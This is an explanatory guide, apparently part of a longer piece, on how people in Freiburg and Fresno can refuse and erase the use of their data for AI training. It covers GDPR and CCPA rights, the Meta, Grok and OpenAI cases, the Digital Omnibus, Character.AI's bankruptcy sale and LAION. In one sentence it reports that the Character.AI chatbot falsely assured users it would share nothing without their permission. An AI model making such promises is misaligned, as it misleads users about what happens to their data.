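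After the EDPB's December opinion, Meta returned with a revised plan to begin training on 27 May 2025. According to Privacy Daily's *Early Engagement with Firms on AI Training Can Lower Privacy Risks* (2025), Meta had followed the DPC's recommendations by rewriting its notices, making its objection form easier to use and giving people more time to respond. It also told them how to switch all their published posts from public to private, which would keep the posts out of training. The DPC required Meta to report by October on how well these measures were working.

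A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta's AI training before it began. heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the organisation sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied for an injunction on 12 May, and that the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction on 23 May, four days before training was due to start.

The court's reasoning followed the three conditions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta stated an economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product, which the court accepted as legitimate. On need, Rouse's *AI vs privacy* reports that the judges thought it practically impossible to anonymise all the data, given the volume that training requires.

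In weighing the two sides, the court relied heavily on the limits Meta had put on its plan. Meta would use only public posts that a search engine can find, and would leave out details such as addresses and licence plate numbers. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* reports that the judges also noted that Meta had announced its plans in 2024, had told users of their right to object and would not begin before the end of May 2025. The right to object was therefore part of what made the training lawful. Much of this reasoning no longer applies if a company's objection form is hard to find or the company ignores objections.

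The court's treatment of sensitive data is easier to criticise. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids the use of data about health, religion, sexual orientation and some other subjects, with a few exceptions, including one for data that a person has "manifestly made public". heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the court applied this exception to people who post sensitive facts about themselves on a public account. The exception does not fit sensitive facts about somebody else, since that person has not published them. The judges thought that in this case the ban takes effect only when the other person asks for the data to be removed from the post or the dataset, though they were not entirely sure.

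Suppose a friend of Katrin's mentions her migraines in a public Facebook post. On the Cologne court's reading, Meta may train on the post until Katrin asks it to stop. She may not know that the post exists, and if she has no Facebook account, she won't have received Meta's notice. Children are in a similar position when adults post about them. A commentator on Mondaq expected criticism of the court's finding that Meta's interest prevailed even over the interests of these groups. The law firm Freshfields (2025), however, found the dismissal convincing and in line with the views of the Irish regulator and the EDPB.

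The court ruled in urgent proceedings, after a preliminary assessment of the law, and its ruling does not bind other courts. The case also concerned public posts on a company's own platforms. A scraper that takes Katrin's forum answer from somebody else's website has never sent her a notice or offered her a form, so it can use only part of the argument.

### Grok, LinkedIn and private messages

The DPC took a harder line with X, formerly Twitter, in a 2024 dispute over its chatbot Grok. The lawyers Kelly and O'Shea write that X had switched on data sharing automatically for users in Europe and added an opt-out setting only later. X relied on legitimate interest. Complainants argued that its September 2023 privacy policy did not make clear that this legal basis covered training models such as Grok.

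In August 2024 the DPC used its power to seek urgent orders from the Irish High Court, which it had not needed to do against Meta. X agreed to suspend its use of data it had gathered from European users' public posts between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The case ended in September, when X agreed to make the suspension permanent. X's opt-out came too late for people whose posts it had collected before offering one, and they were protected only because the regulator acted. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the training of Grok on public posts.

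LinkedIn let users refuse AI training through either a switch in their account settings or an objection form. In its statement on the plan, the DPC described both as ways to assert the right to object under the GDPR. A person who uses such a switch therefore need not also write a letter, although a letter creates a better record if the company later mishandles the objection.

The DPC's most recent intervention concerns AI agents, programs that act for a user in other services, for instance by reading and answering email. According to DPC (2026), a statement published on 4 December, several companies had planned to train AI on data that their agents extracted from private message services. The regulator told them this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The commitment matters most to people who never chose to use an agent. If Katrin emails a friend whose agent reads the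 inbox, the agent's provider gets her message too, and she has no account with that provider through which to refuse training.

The DPC did not name the companies, so Katrin cannot tell whether her provider is one of them. A commitment is also weaker than a formal decision, although the regulator says it will act where necessary to uphold it. The statement refers to email and direct messages, and does not clearly cover what a person types into a chatbot.

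Katrin has a separate argument about her migraines. The DPC told the companies that they may not train on health data and other sensitive categories unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and several have agreed not to train on such data. Legitimate interest alone does not satisfy Article 9. Katrin described her migraines in a private chat, so the company cannot rely on the Cologne court's reasoning to argue that she made the information public. It would need another Article 9 exception, most likely her explicit consent.

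### Chatbot settings

The quickest way to refuse training on chatbot conversations is to change an account setting. The table gives the terms that three large providers described for personal accounts in autumn 2025. These may have changed, so users should check the current wording next to the setting. Business accounts have separate terms.

| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) | Gemini (Google) |
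|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | "Improve the model for everyone" | A switch allowing the use of chats to improve Claude | "Keep Activity" |
| Default for adults | On | The user had to choose; the notice to existing users showed the switch already on | On |
| Switching it off | Keeps new chats out of training | Keeps chats out of future training | Keeps new chats out of training |
| Past chats | Models that OpenAI has already trained do not change | Models already trained, and training already under way, do not change; chats from before the 2025 terms were included only if the user resumed them | Chats that human reviewers have already seen stay in Google's hands |
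| Retention | Until the user deletes a chat, then normally up to 30 days | Five years with training on; 30 days with it off | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years for chats seen by reviewers |

None of the three switches removes anything from a trained model, so a new user should set the switch before the first conversation. Under Anthropic's terms, a user who allows training also agrees to have her chats kept for years, which exposes her whole history to any later breach or change of policy.

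If Katrin turns off Google's "Keep Activity" setting to avoid training, she also loses her saved history. ChatGPT lets her refuse training and keep her history.

Even when users had opted out of training, OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on a whole conversation if they gave an answer in it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Katrin should therefore switch off the training setting, avoid the rating buttons and delete the chats about her migraines. Because she is in Freiburg, where the GDPR applies, she should also send an Article 21 objection about the chats already in her account. The setting covers new conversations, but it may not stop OpenAI from training on old ones it has stored but not yet used.

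### The weaker position in California

Katrin in Fresno may see the same switch on the same chatbot, but the company offers it voluntarily. The CCPA gives her no general right to refuse training, because its opt-out covers only the sale and sharing of data.

The opt-out does help when a company sells data. The CCPA treats a transfer for money or other valuable consideration as a sale, so a chatbot company that licensed conversations to another developer would normally have to honour Katrin's refusal. She can send this refusal to every site she visits by turning on Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that businesses must treat as an opt-out. The opt-out does less for her forum answers, which probably fall outside the law as publicly available information. It also does not cover transfers to a contractor that handles data only on the company's behalf, because those are not sales.

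Her right to limit the use of sensitive information looks more promising, because the CCPA treats health information as sensitive. However, the right applies only if a business processes the information to infer characteristics about the person. The chatbot company would probably say that it is trying to improve its model's answers, not to learn who gets migraines.

California came close to a broader right. *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2024), a staff memo to the privacy agency's board, described draft regulations that would have let people opt out of having their information used to train *automated decision-making technology* in certain situations. The term covers software that makes or heavily influences decisions about people. Developers of large language models trained on personal information would also have had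 to send the agency risk assessments.

In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency's board removed a proposed right to opt out of training before adopting its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect on 1 January 2026. From January 2027, the regulations let people opt out of a business's use of this technology to make significant decisions about them, such as those on loans, housing, jobs or health care. Someone can then ask a lender not to let software decide her application, but she cannot use the same rule to stop the lender from training that software on her file. A business must still assess the risks before it uses personal information to train technology for significant decisions, or for recognising faces or emotions, but it owes that duty to the agency, and individuals cannot use it to make a request.

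### The Digital Omnibus

Katrin's right to object could change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would name the development and operation of AI as a possible legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* notes that a company would still have to pass the tests of need and balance, and would have to offer "an unconditional right to object". Katrin could then refuse without describing her situation, and the company could not override her refusal by citing compelling grounds.

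The proposal has to pass both the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, argued in February 2026 that the provision was unnecessary because the law already allowed what it would permit.

The member states then changed course more than once. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April that their latest draft explicitly rejected Article 88c. By 21 May, according to the legal news service MLex, a new draft again contained language on legitimate interest for AI. Denmark still complained, in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), that removing Article 88c left little real simplification for AI. *Digital Omnibus*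 (2026), an article from the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that the Council took the item off its agenda in late June because Germany and seven other states wanted more time.

On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed a negotiating position that brings the idea back as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) gives its main terms in *Daten-Omnibus*. A company could process personal data to develop or run an AI system on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would still apply, because it is part of that legal basis. Sensitive data could be present in training data only incidentally, and a company that found such data would have to delete it. If deletion were not technically possible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

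The Council's text offers a weaker right to object than the Commission's. It refers to the existing right in Article 21, which requires people to give personal grounds and lets the company argue that it has compelling grounds to continue. Cornelißen reads the text as extending that right to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Under that reading, Katrin could object even if her chatbot company relied on a contract with her, which she cannot do now.

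noyb, in *AI* (2026), reads the same article much more darkly. It argues that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because the right applies anyway, and that the new provision would in practice settle the balance in the companies' favour before anyone had weighed it. The permission would reach data that people entered decades ago and people who were never customers of an AI company. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". noyb also expects American companies to benefit most, since few European firms have comparable stores of data or the money to compete.

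Supporters of the Commission's provision want more legal certainty. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, observes that companies often struggle to rely on legitimate interest for AI even though regulators accept it in principle. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, counts the provision as a gain because it confirms that consent is not the only basis for training at scale, but warns that other parts of the package could bring uncertainty back. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026) argues that start-ups face differing national enforcement while competitors in the United States and China train under friendlier rules. Minister Thomas Byrne, speaking for the Irish presidency of the Council, said the package would cut compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation", according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance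 on Digital Omnibus*.

noyb overstates the text when it describes AI processing as automatically lawful, at least if Cornelißen's account of the balancing test is right. Its worry about the effect is more reasonable. Today a developer has to persuade a regulator or a judge that training on people's data can be a legitimate interest and that its own training passes the test. If legislators settle the general question, people who object will be left arguing about the details of each case, usually without knowing them. The certainty that start-ups want would be equally useful to the companies that already hold the most data.

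Accounts of Germany's vote conflict. noyb wrote that the Council approved the text with Germany's support, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that Germany voted against it together with Austria and Estonia. Cornelißen says the same but cites netzpolitik.org, so that is not independent confirmation. Rudl's report is probably right, since it names all three opponents and describes the German government's complaints.

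Two weeks before the vote, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Germany was pressing harder than any other state for deregulation and had proposed exempting certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether. A German "no" would therefore not mean that the government was defending people like Katrin. Spain, by contrast, wanted companies to still have to justify any use of real personal data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not contain special rules for one technology.

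The Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Two of its committees published a joint draft in June 2026, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes as largely preserving existing safeguards for people's rights. Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments. The two lead negotiators disagree openly. Ströbele Romero quotes the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection, while her conservative colleague Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and doubts that Europe will ever have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can negotiations with the Council begin. Until a final text takes effect, Katrin's objection rests on the current Article 21.

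## Deleting data from the service that collected it

An objection can keep Katrin's data out of a company's next model, but the company may still store it. She has the best chance of getting it erased at the forum and the chatbot company, where she has accounts, although their delete buttons often do less than she would expect.

### Writing the request

Katrin should press the delete buttons for her posts and chats, and also send a written request, because a button may not reach copies outside her account. Before doing either, she should save anything she wants to keep. Her chats about the landlord could be useful evidence in that dispute, and a company cannot give her a copy of data it has erased. Her letter to the chatbot company might read:

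> I request erasure of my personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR. This covers my account record, chats, uploaded files, ratings of answers, any "memories" your service has stored about me, and any copies you have set aside to train or test models. I withdraw any consent I gave, and I object to any use that rests on legitimate interest, because the chats describe my health. Please inform everyone who has received the data of the erasure, and tell me who they are. If you keep anything, please tell me what, why and until when. When will the data be gone from your backups?

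The letter cites both consent and legitimate interest because Katrin may not know which basis the company relies on. She asks who received the data because the company has to name the recipients only if she asks. Listing the kinds of data also helps, because a company may assume that a request leaves some of them out. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), a report on how organisations handle erasure, describes an organisation that assumed requests never covered emails.

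In Fresno, she can ask the company to delete her personal information without needing a legal ground. California's regulations let a business ask her to confirm an online request in a second step, so she should check her email after sending it.

Some companies ask for a passport or identity card before deleting data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Cross-border complaint* describes one such case. A man abandoned opening an account on an accommodation booking site and asked the site to erase his data. The site demanded an identity document, but deleted the account without one after the regulator intervened. The case was settled, so the regulator did not rule that the demand was unlawful. It was also an easy case because the account had never been used for a booking. Katrin can write from her account's email address or send the request while logged in, which would prove more than he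 could. If the company still wants her passport, she can ask what reasonable doubt about her identity remains.

### Hiding, closing and erasing

If Katrin sets her photo page to private, strangers and crawlers can no longer open it, but the host still stores every picture. Many forums similarly remove a deleted post from the page but keep its text in the database and let moderators read it. Closing her account stops her from logging in but may leave her profile and email address in place. Removing an app from her phone changes nothing on the company's servers. Article 17 requires the company to stop holding the data in any form that relates to her.

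A few national regulators told the EDPB about organisations that let people delete an account or profile but kept the data on their internal systems, believing they had complied with an erasure request. So Katrin should not accept "your account has been closed" as an answer to hers.

Backups are harder to deal with. Companies keep them to recover from accidents and attacks, and removing one person's records can damage the whole copy. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup may not always be advisable, but it then expects the organisation to record erasure requests and apply them again if it restores the backup. Many organisations had no such procedure. Some waited until a newer backup overwrote the old one, for instance after a month, and others replaced the person's data with random characters. If Katrin's chatbot company overwrites its backups every month, it should answer her last question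 with a date a few weeks away. A company that cannot give a date probably has no procedure for deleting data from its backups.

Companies often anonymise data instead of deleting it, usually to keep it for statistics. This is lawful if nobody can identify the person afterwards. Several regulators found organisations that had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which does not meet that standard. Large organisations did not always anonymise data better than medium-sized ones.

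Replacing Katrin's username, nordlicht77, with "deleted user" is not enough to anonymise her forum post. The remark about the night shift still points to a laboratory worker in Freiburg, and anyone with an older copy of the page can search for one of her sentences and find the username beside it. The forum also has to cut the remark, and preferably any other personal details in her other answers. She can help by sending a list of these details.

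### Copies already in the training pipeline

If the chatbot company copied Katrin's chat into a training dataset on Sunday, deleting the chat on Monday removes it from her account but not necessarily from the dataset.

OpenAI usually erases a deleted chat within 30 days unless it must keep the chat for legal or security reasons, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). In 2025, OpenAI's help pages added another exception, for chats it had already stripped of identifiers and separated from the user's account. Copies kept for training seem the most likely to fall under this exception.

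In its 2025 terms, Anthropic said it would not use a deleted conversation in future training. At Google, deleting a chat did not remove the copies that human reviewers had already seen.

A deletion made today therefore works best on chats that are not yet in a dataset. For chats already in one, the outcome depends largely on whether the company's copy is really anonymous. A conversation about migraines, a landlord in Freiburg and a night job at a hospital laboratory may identify Katrin even without her name or account number. If so, it is still personal data under the GDPR, and her request covers it. Quoting an exact sentence from each chat would help the company find it, as in an access request. In Fresno she can make the same argument, because the CCPA treats data as deidentified only if the business could not reasonably use it to infer information about her.

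### How well organisations handle erasure requests

The best evidence on how organisations handle erasure comes from the EDPB's coordinated action in 2025, when 764 controllers answered a shared questionnaire from 32 data protection authorities. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 only gathered facts. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average, and a few rated it high.

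The EDPB's report lists seven recurring failures:

- Organisations had no written procedure for requests, or an incomplete or outdated one. Seventeen authorities raised this.
- Staff had little or no training, so they could miss a request or send it to the wrong department.
- People received too little information about the right, about how to use it or about why a request had failed. Thirteen authorities raised this.
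- Organisations applied the exceptions automatically, without looking at the individual request.
- Organisations did not know how long they should keep data. One applied its longest retention period to everything.
- Half of the authorities had concerns about backups.
- Organisations relied on weak anonymisation in place of deletion.

The report describes common mistakes well, but it cannot show how often organisations make them. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and fewer than one in ten replied. Four authorities that wrote to very large numbers of controllers had response rates between 0.6% and 14%. The report suggests that some organisations did not reply because they feared an investigation. Those that replied were probably better prepared than those that did not. In some countries organisations could answer anonymously, and not every authority checked the answers against internal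 documents.

Organisations' self-reported failures are more believable than their self-reported successes, since an organisation has little reason to invent a missing procedure. It may also sincerely report that it erases everything when an old system still holds a copy.

More than half of the survey replies came from public bodies, half of them local authorities, and few came from technology companies. Most respondents had not received a single erasure request in the previous two years. The survey therefore gives little idea of how a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users handles a request to erase training copies. The formal investigations are stronger evidence, but each covered only three to nine organisations. Authorities that took enforcement action found that organisations' refusals of requests were mostly justified.

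The report also mentions a case about an internet forum, in which the Finnish authority decided that a person had the right to have their personal data removed because they were under age when they posted the messages. The decision is a good precedent, at least in Finland, for adults who want their old teenage posts erased.

### Stack Overflow restores its users' answers

In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers, agreed to give OpenAI access to its content. Bilic Arar's *Do not delete* reports that OpenAI would use the material to improve its models and credit the site's community in ChatGPT. Some users had not expected this use of their answers and began to delete or rewrite them.

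The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Stack Overflow reversed one user's changes to his most highly rated answers and banned him for seven days. The moderators argued that the posts were part of a collective work and that users could delete them only in exceptional cases. Other users received similar bans and were warned not to delete anything when they came back.

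The users protested with the site's edit and delete functions, which the site could treat as a breach of its rules. A forum cannot use its rules to cancel the legal right to erasure under Article 17. But an Article 17 request would have covered only personal data, and the users mainly wanted to withdraw their code and explanations.

Rewriting a post may also fail to remove the original, because a forum that keeps earlier versions can restore it and can in principle supply it to a buyer. If Katrin replaces her Python answer with a row of dots, the only result will probably be that the forum suspends her. It is better to write to the forum's privacy contact and ask it to erase the remark from every stored version.

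### A court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that the judge wanted to find out whether users who had infringed copyright were especially likely to delete their chats.

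The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software calls its models. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, it also covered temporary chats, which users had been told would not last. The versions for large companies and universities were exempt, as were API customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing.

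OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the news organisations that the judge approved on 9 October. The company still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* notes that OpenAI also still had to preserve chats from certain accounts.

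| Date Katrin deleted a ChatGPT conversation | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Before about 13 April 2025 | The 30 days had normally run out before the order, so OpenAI had erased it |
| Mid-April to 26 September 2025, in Fresno | OpenAI kept it, and in October 2025 it still had to |
| Mid-April to 26 September 2025, in Freiburg | OpenAI kept it at first, but the October agreement freed it from having to |
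| After 26 September 2025 | The normal 30 days apply, unless the account is one of those the parties agreed to preserve |

The April date is an inference from OpenAI's 30-day policy, but it fits the company's statement that the data it still holds run from April to September 2025.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it kept the saved chats in a separate system, that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that it used them solely to meet legal obligations. The order did not change users' training settings. OpenAI was fighting the order and had an interest in reassuring its customers, but it also had good reason not to misdescribe evidence in a court case.

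Katrin could not have prevented this with a better request. California's law does not require a business to break a court order. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or a member state's law, so an American order does not fit it, and OpenAI would probably have relied on the exception for legal claims instead. Deleting early protects users most in this situation, because a court cannot order a company to preserve chats it has already erased.

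### Character.AI's users and the bankruptcy sale

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, and users have often treated these chatbots as friends or therapists. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked the court to let it sell its assets. Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that these assets included its models, its training datasets and its users' private conversations.

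*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an independent privacy expert to advise the court. The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and quoted the chatbot assuring users that it would share nothing without their permission. Chatbots can make up such promises, so users should rely on the written policy instead.

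Character.AI's proposed buyer was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in November with backing from the investment firm Octave Advisors. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) analyses the contract the two companies signed on 16 November. The contract required a court order that would let the chats move without further consent and free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI made some promises about users' consent, but these lapsed at closing, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for afterwards.

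Forty-two attorneys general opposed the planned auction of Character AI users' private chats. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. It warned that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete the data.

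The warning fairly describes the sale terms, but privacy law may still bind the buyer. If the buyer runs the service in the EU, it becomes a controller there and must answer erasure requests. The CCPA applies only if the buyer meets one of the law's thresholds. A new company has no revenue from the preceding year, so it might dispute that the law applies, although taking over the records of so many Californians may meet the volume threshold. Consumers cannot stop the transfer by opting out of the sale of their data, because the CCPA does not treat the transfer of a whole business in bankruptcy as a sale.

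Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, but that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. This may not protect children who gave a false age when signing up. The announcement gives no date for erasing the minors' data that stays behind.

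As of 5 December the court had not approved the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the deal around 31 December. Users who want their chats erased should ask before the sale closes, while the company that collected the data still controls it, and keep the reply. They can send the same request to the buyer afterwards.

### Katrin's forum account and chat history

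Katrin's providers are neither bankrupt nor under a preservation order. The table applies only if the forum and the chatbot company are each covered by the law in question and have no other reason to keep the data.

| Data | Freiburg | Fresno |
|---|---|---|
| Forum account and email address | The forum must erase them when she leaves | The forum must delete them |
| Username and night-shift remark in the post | She has a strong claim to have both removed | The forum can probably refuse, because she made them public |
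| The twelve lines of Python | The forum can keep them | The forum can keep them |
| Chats stored in her account | The company must erase them | The company must delete them |
| Training copies of her chats | The company must erase them if they still identify her | The company must delete them unless it has deidentified them |
| Backups | The data should go when the backup expires, and stay out of any restored system | The company can wait until it restores or uses the backup |

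If Katrin in Fresno wants the remark taken down, she may do better to ask a moderator politely, since many forums remove personal details on request.

About a month after the company confirms the erasure, she should send it a new access request. The company should either hold nothing except its record of her request or be able to tell her what it kept and why. She can also search the web for a sentence from her forum post to see whether the remark is still on the forum or on another site that copied it.

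## Deleting data from scraped datasets and data brokers

Suppose the forum has removed the night-shift remark from Katrin's post. This does not change the copy that a crawler saved on its operator's computers in 2022. On its next visit, the crawler will save the corrected page without replacing the old one. Common Crawl has published a new snapshot of the web every month or two for more than a decade. Dataset makers often combine many snapshots, remove duplicates and publish the result, which other developers download and cut down for their own purposes. The forum's deletion keeps the remark out of later snapshots, but someone has to find the holder of each older copy and get them to delete the remark.

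### Passing a deletion request on

Two provisions of the GDPR require the forum to notify others about the erasure. Under Article 19, it must tell recipients to whom it disclosed the post, such as a developer with a licence, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 17(2) applies to data the forum has made public. It requires the forum to take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that Katrin wants them to erase any links to the data and any copies.

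Both duties only require the forum to send a message, not to make sure that anyone deletes the data. A scraper that receives the message decides for itself whether Katrin has a ground for erasure against it. If she withdraws her consent, the forum might have to erase her data while the scraper does not, because the scraper relied on legitimate interest rather than consent. Article 17(2) also applies only when the forum is obliged to erase. If Katrin just presses the delete button, the forum may never consider whether it is obliged to, which is another reason to send a written request.

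The EU's Court of Justice applied these duties strictly in a 2022 case about telephone directories. A customer of the telephone operator Telenet asked the Belgian company Proximus to leave his number out of its directories. Proximus did so, but an update from Telenet later put the number back. The Court held that Proximus had to tell Telenet, and the other directory publishers it had supplied, that he had withdrawn his consent. Proximus also had to take reasonable steps to inform search engines. The ruling may be harder to apply to scraped datasets, because every directory in that chain relied on the same consent and Proximus knew whom to tell.

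A forum rarely knows who scraped it, although it may have some idea. Well-behaved crawlers give their name with each page request, and web servers usually log it. Katrin can ask the forum to check its logs, and to name the recipients it has informed. Then she can write to the holders herself:

> I request under Article 17 of the GDPR that you erase the records listed below from every version of your datasets, including filtered and archived ones. I also object under Article 21 to any further use of them. For each record I give the page address, the date and an exact sentence so you can find it. Please exclude these addresses from future collection, inform everyone you have passed the data to, and tell me who they are.

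The objection is worth including even if the holder says it cannot identify her, because the exemption for controllers that cannot identify people covers Articles 15 to 20, and the right to object is in Article 21. In practice the holder still has to find the record before it can stop using it, so she should give the addresses and sentences.

Katrin may need to send her letter to more than one company. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, a scraper that works on a developer's documented instructions may be only a processor, in which case she would write to the developer. If the developer instead took over a dataset that someone else had already scraped, the two are in principle separate controllers, and she would need to write to both, because the scraper is not responsible for what the developer does with the data. If they planned the collection and the training together, they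 are jointly responsible, and the GDPR lets her use her rights against either.

### What the EDPB expects of scrapers

The same EDPB draft, Guidelines 03/2026, describes how developers should keep unnecessary personal data out of their datasets. It does not cover organisations that scrape only to supply others, such as Common Crawl, but the GDPR can still apply to them.

Besides skipping sites that oppose scraping, a developer should leave out sites used mainly by minors. A login or CAPTCHA counts as opposition, just as robots.txt does. During and after collection, the developer should use filters that recognise personal data by its format, such as telephone and social security numbers, and replace or anonymise what it can. Such a filter would catch a phone number in Katrin's post but not the remark about the night shift, which has no distinctive format.

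A forum's stance on scraping also affects Katrin's claim. In one of the EDPB's examples, a forum blocks scrapers and declares that nobody may use its members' data for AI, so members cannot reasonably expect that use. In another, the forum is open and warns its members about scraping, so they can reasonably expect it. Katrin can argue that a developer who ignored the first forum's ban processed her data unlawfully from the start, which is a ground for erasure that does not depend on her personal situation. Against a developer who scraped the second forum, she will more likely have to rely on an objection. The EDPB says explicitly that a forum does not consent on its members' behalf by having no robots.txt file.

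The draft is more generous to text developers than its list of precautions suggests. The EDPB considers that the balancing test "may generally be considered as met" if a developer does all of the following:

- It uses only freely accessible sources where people have manifestly made the content public.
- It respects copyright holders' objections.
- It limits memorisation and problematic outputs.
- It helps people exercise their rights where it can identify them.
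- It names its sources in its privacy policy.

A company fails the test if it collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator without extra protection against misuse. Katrin's beach photographs probably fall somewhere between these examples, and the EDPB gives no example involving image models.

Two further suggestions would help Katrin. The developer can delete or anonymise unnecessary data as soon as possible, and it can keep an opt-out list where people identify themselves on a given site, even before it has collected anything from that site. Katrin could enter nordlicht77 and the forum's address, and a program could skip her posts in every later crawl. The developer would have to store her username to do this, which seems a reasonable trade-off. But these are measures a company may adopt to help its interests outweigh hers, and she cannot demand that it keep such a list. She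 will have to see whether the final version of the guidelines strengthens either measure.

### Sensitive data collected by accident

Health information, political opinions and the other categories of data in Article 9 raise a harder problem, because scrapers cannot avoid collecting some of this data and legitimate interest does not justify using it. For example, a friend's public blog might mention Katrin's migraines. A strict reading of the GDPR would make nearly every large web dataset unlawful.

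The EDPB's solution comes from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. The Court of Justice decided that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The ban takes effect when the engine shows a link in the results for someone's name, and the engine must check the link when that person asks. It does not have to check every page before listing it.

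The EDPB thinks this reasoning can cover scraping if a developer proves four things:

- Its processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's.
- It collects sensitive data only incidentally, never on purpose.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether such data is present, and so to keep it out.
- It takes the measures within its power to prevent the data from spreading.

Before collection, the developer must set up filters and exclude sites that by their nature contain sensitive data. It must then delete any sensitive data that gets through, immediately or as soon as it identifies it. It must also test the model and filter its outputs.

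The comparison between AI developers and search engines is the weakest part of the draft's argument. A search engine sends users to a page and can drop a link without rebuilding anything. An AI developer copies the text, keeps it and trains a model on it, and the EDPB itself notes that personal data is hard to delete from a model afterwards. The draft does not specify which similarities are "relevant", and a regulator that read the word strictly might find few.

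If the reasoning holds, though, Katrin has a stronger right to have the passage about her migraines deleted than the night-shift remark. The developer must delete the passage when her request is a "plausible indication" that it concerns sensitive data, so she does not have to send a diagnosis or win a balancing test. In the Meta case, the Cologne court also thought that the ban on processing third parties' sensitive data might apply only once they make a request. The EDPB's version is stricter for the company because a developer that made no effort to filter beforehand could not rely on it.

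### Removal requests to LAION and Common Crawl

What happens when people actually ask? The documented cases are few, and most concern two non-profit organisations whose data feeds many commercial models.

LAION, an association in Hamburg, publishes lists of links to images with their captions. In September 2022 Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica that an artist known as Lapine had found photographs of her face in LAION-5B. Her doctor had taken them in 2013 for her medical file. A LAION engineer advised her to ask the website hosting the pictures to remove them, because LAION hosted none. In 2023 the photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures and got a similar answer. LAION's lawyers also demanded about €887 from him because they considered his copyright claim unjustified. A Hamburg court dismissed his copyright suit in 2024.

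That answer is weaker under the GDPR. A caption with Katrin's full name and a link to her photograph is information about an identifiable person, wherever the picture is stored, and Article 17(2) mentions links as well as copies. LAION's better defence would be the exception for scientific research, but it would have to show that removing one line from the dataset would seriously impair the research.

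LAION has removed links from its dataset. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2024 that it had found 170 photographs of Brazilian children after examining less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B. LAION agreed to remove the links but noted that the pictures would still be on the web. Removing a link also doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

Old copies of the list also survive. LAION withdrew the whole dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse images, and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. It urged laboratories to switch to the new version but could not compel them, and the old one had been available for 21 months before it was withdrawn. Since LAION could not enforce even that change, Katrin should not expect the removal of a beach photograph from the list to reach many existing copies.

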